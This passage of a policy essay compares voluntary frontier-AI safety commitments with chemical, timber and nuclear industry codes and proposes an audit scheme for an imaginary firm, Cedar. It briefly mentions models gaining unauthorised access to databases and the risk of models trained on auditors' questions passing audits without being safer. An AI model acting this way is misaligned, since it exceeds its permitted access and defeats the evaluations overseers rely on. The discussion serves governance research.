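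The small number of firms should make deepening easier, because the accord's six signatories can watch one another closely, as nuclear companies do. It also reduces the unilateralist's curse, which is the problem that when many people decide separately whether to do something risky, the most mistaken of them may act even if all mean well. If each firm has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one does so is 26 per cent with six firms and 79 per cent with thirty.

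von Knebel concludes that AI standards should concentrate on the few most influential developers instead of seeking wide support, as Responsible Care did. But an association of six would find it hard to expel anyone, because it would lose its hold over one of the developers that most need supervision.

### Harm that is hard to count

Federal law made plants report their toxic releases in pounds, which let King and Lenox show that Responsible Care members were not cutting pollution faster than other firms. AI firms publish no comparable figure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, and it lets government bodies check what companies tell them.

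AI incident reports are much harder to compare than figures for pounds of solvent released. If one firm reports twelve incidents and another reports two, the first may have more dangerous models, more customers or better monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies report outside assessments inconsistently and that, by some analyses, the quality of reporting has declined. Critics will therefore struggle to make comparisons like those that embarrassed the chemical industry, which makes stagnation more likely. Lawmakers could fix this, since the chemical register was also created by law.

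The worst harms from AI may also be so rare that nobody can judge a code by its results. Suppose each of six firms has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of a decade without one would be 55 per cent, or 74 per cent if audits halved the risk. Since a quiet decade would be fairly likely either way, it would be weak evidence of whether the audits worked.

Disasters have often pushed industries into stricter rules. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, cites a 1911 dam collapse in Pennsylvania that killed 78 people, after which the state passed its first dam safety law. An AI catastrophe might be too large to learn from in this way. Smaller incidents can serve as warnings, and GovAI notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. But as the slow response to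 Bhopal suggests, one alarming event may not sustain pressure for stricter rules for long.

### Buyers and insurers

Businesses and governments renew their contracts for AI services, so they could keep up pressure as timber retailers did. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, with the strongest requirements for uses such as health and defence.

AI buyers have less choice, however. A retailer could replace one sawmill with another, but a hospital that wants one of the best models must choose among a handful of developers. If none of them has a suitable audit, the hospital will probably stop requiring one. Buyers also care more about faults that hurt them, such as leaked records, than about whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon. B&Q had little direct stake in tropical forests either until campaigners and journalists embarrassed it.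 AI campaigners would have to embarrass large customers too, but so far they have mostly targeted the developers.

Insurers could also apply repeated pressure. Von Knebel cites brokers who offered chemical companies discounts of up to 30 per cent on pollution insurance, depending on how fully the companies had adopted Responsible Care. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to members of INPO, the industry's safety body. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that a legal duty to buy insurance could similarly draw AI firms into a common body.

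Insurance has limits, though. The paper estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, far less than the cost of the worst accidents experts fear. Nuclear operators also had liability insurance from another insurer before Three Mile Island, and it did not prevent the accident. Buyers and insurers could deepen AI commitments, but they have not yet applied this kind of steady pressure.

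### Rivalry and speed

Wildeford compares AI firms to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating even though both would do better if neither cheated. All the firms benefit if all are careful, but a firm that skips precautions can overtake the rest. In 2018, after employees protested, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

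Chemical and timber companies had competitors too, and their codes still deepened, but delay hurts an AI firm much more. A developer with a three-month lead over its nearest rival could easily afford a $10 million audit, but it would lose half its lead if the audit held up its next model for six weeks. Competition should therefore weaken rules that delay releases more than rules that only cost money. Anthropic's record fits this prediction, since the company added reports and outside reviews to its policy while it weakened its promise to pause.

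Rivalry between countries makes the problem worse. FSC certifiers could inspect forests and sawmills abroad, but Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release. They also warn that laws on data transfers may keep foreign auditors out. At least one Chinese laboratory mentions third-party audits in its risk framework, so the absence of audits does not prove that Chinese firms are uninterested. Still, American firms have an argument for weakening their own rules as long as they can say that foreign competitors escape them.

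The pace of the technology has mixed effects. Von Knebel quotes an official of the American chemical association who said that a code needs review every five to seven years and that Responsible Care had gone "stale" in the late 1990s. A developer that releases a major model every four months will release nine during a three-year audit cycle like the chemical association's. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

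AI firms have also changed their rules much faster. They accepted the idea of outside auditors a little over three years after their first White House promises, while the American chemical association took 14 years to approve compulsory audits. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in under three years. But a firm that can tighten a rule in a few months can loosen it just as fast, so speed favours deepening only if someone outside the firm has a say in the changes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that when Anthropic weakened some commitments in May 2025, no outside body could object or impose consequences. At the FSC, by contrast, companies needed the votes of other groups to change the rule on intact forest.

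### Where writers on AI disagree

Von Knebel sees a case for adopting AI standards early, even if they prove too weak at first, because the American association began Responsible Care with a weak code and strengthened it later. Von Knebel also suggests that a particularly responsible developer should lead, so that its habits spread to the others, and that liability for harm could be a strong incentive to take part.

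The history of one code shows that weak codes can become stronger, but not that they are likely to. Von Knebel acknowledges that weak standards could give people a false sense of security. A leading developer can also spread bad practices. Other firms followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, and they could follow it in making their promises depend on what competitors do.

Simpson and colleagues draw lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing AI because AI firms have the expertise and resources. They address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, which suggests that they do not expect industry bodies to work alone. Industry bodies did not work alone in aviation or nuclear power either. CFG, a European think tank, found that in both industries, as in food and pharmaceuticals, government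 agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and developers must show that their products are safe enough. These industries therefore offer better evidence for self-regulation backed by a regulator than for voluntary promises.

Other writers expect voluntary commitments to fail under competition. After the White House accord, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). RAND, which studied seven American security regimes, also questions whether self-regulation is adequate under competitive pressure, but it warns that very strict rules could hold back innovation and small firms. By contrast, Londono calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation (*The Joint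 Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

Many of these writers could agree that voluntary commitments are a useful first stage. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) judged that self-regulation would probably not be enough for frontier models but often provides the foundation for later rules. Wildeford describes how early airlines' voluntary practices became the basis of federal aviation rules. Courts can also use an industry's common practice to decide whether a company was negligent, so a voluntary promise may gain legal force before any new law passes. Lawyers for Canadian chemical companies feared this in 1983, which suggests that the legal risk may also discourage firms from making specific promises.

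The main disagreement is over whether there is time for this process. Aviation had decades, and Wildeford doubts that AI will have as long. The process also needs a government willing to finish it. Duball reported in September 2026 that President Trump still opposed federal legislation on AI and that Congress was deadlocked. The older codes give little reason to expect firms to keep tightening their promises if they stop believing that a law may follow.

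### An audit on the model of Responsible Care

The accord will soon provide a real case. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six firms have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Some auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. The firms have set no date for finishing the audits, and the pledges are voluntary.

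The firms could instead form an association and make audits compulsory for members, as American chemical companies did. The table sets out a basic version of this scheme, which copies the Responsible Care rules, and one possible change to each part.

| | Basic version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Each firm chooses from an approved list | The association draws a qualified auditor at random |
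| Payment | Each firm pays its own auditor | All firms pay into a common fund |
| What the auditor checks | Written procedures, every three years | The models and their safeguards, at each major release |
| What the public sees | Whether the firm has a certificate | A summary of the findings |

An imaginary firm called Cedar requires its staff to test every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. In a basic audit, the auditor reads the rule, interviews the person in charge and finds a signed form for each model. Cedar gets its certificate even if its tests were too weak to reveal anything. The studies of Responsible Care certification suggest that such an audit would change little on average, though it might help a firm that had no procedures at all.

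The evidence from Gujarat and Italy suggests that auditors would report more honestly if the association chose them at random. Finding enough qualified people would be difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for the specialised bodies that assess frontier AI, and many other experts own shares in the firms. A simple draw might also send biologists to inspect Cedar's computer security. The association could avoid this by keeping a separate pool for each subject and making one lead auditor responsible for the whole report.

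The older evidence predicts a smaller gain from changing only who pays. But payment matters more in AI because there are so few firms. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were the six AI firms would get about 17 per cent from each if it worked equally for all of them. A common fund would solve this problem, unless the firms controlled the fund and could use it to punish a strict auditor. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, regulators or business customers, but recommend no single model because there is so little evidence.

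Someone would also need to check the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will do this, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that without rules, careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Both writers work for companies that sell audits, so they have an interest in the answer, but the Gujarat trial supports their concern. The association could have a second team repeat a sample of the tests, as in that trial. California has begun to supervise the market with a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

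Changing what auditors check would probably affect Cedar's conduct most. For example, the association could require safeguards to block at least 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get help with a serious cyberattack, and have auditors test this by making their own attempts. The FSC's intact-forest rule suggests that a numerical threshold can work, but also that AI firms might leave the association or press for a lower threshold.

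Such a test takes time and access. If one attempt in 200 gets past Cedar's safeguards, an auditor who makes 100 attempts has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failure. With 1,000 attempts, that chance falls below 1 per cent. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators often have only days or weeks, and sometimes no more access than an ordinary customer. They recommend reviewing management once or twice a year, testing models when a firm makes a major change and using automatic monitoring in between. They also want firms to promise not to train models on the auditors' questions, because a model trained on them could pass without being any safer.

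If the auditor finds that Cedar's safeguards fail, the White House accord would send the report to a committee of Cedar's own board, which may prefer to release the model anyway. If the association publishes a summary, customers and campaigners can respond, as they can to the FSC's audit summaries. The GNI's experience suggests that Cedar might show its auditor less if it expected publicity. A detailed report could also help attackers. The association could reduce both problems by immediately publishing the result and a deadline for repairs, but keeping the method secret until Cedar had fixed the fault.

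The Gujarat trial is the best reason to send the full report to a regulator, which could order Cedar to delay the model, whereas the association could only expel Cedar.

Together, these changes would make the audit much more likely to find faults and get them fixed, but they would also give Cedar more reason to resign. Expulsion or resignation would do it little harm unless insurers or government buyers dealt only with members. A law could address this more directly by making outside reviews compulsory, so that a firm could not avoid them by leaving an association. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports such a law.
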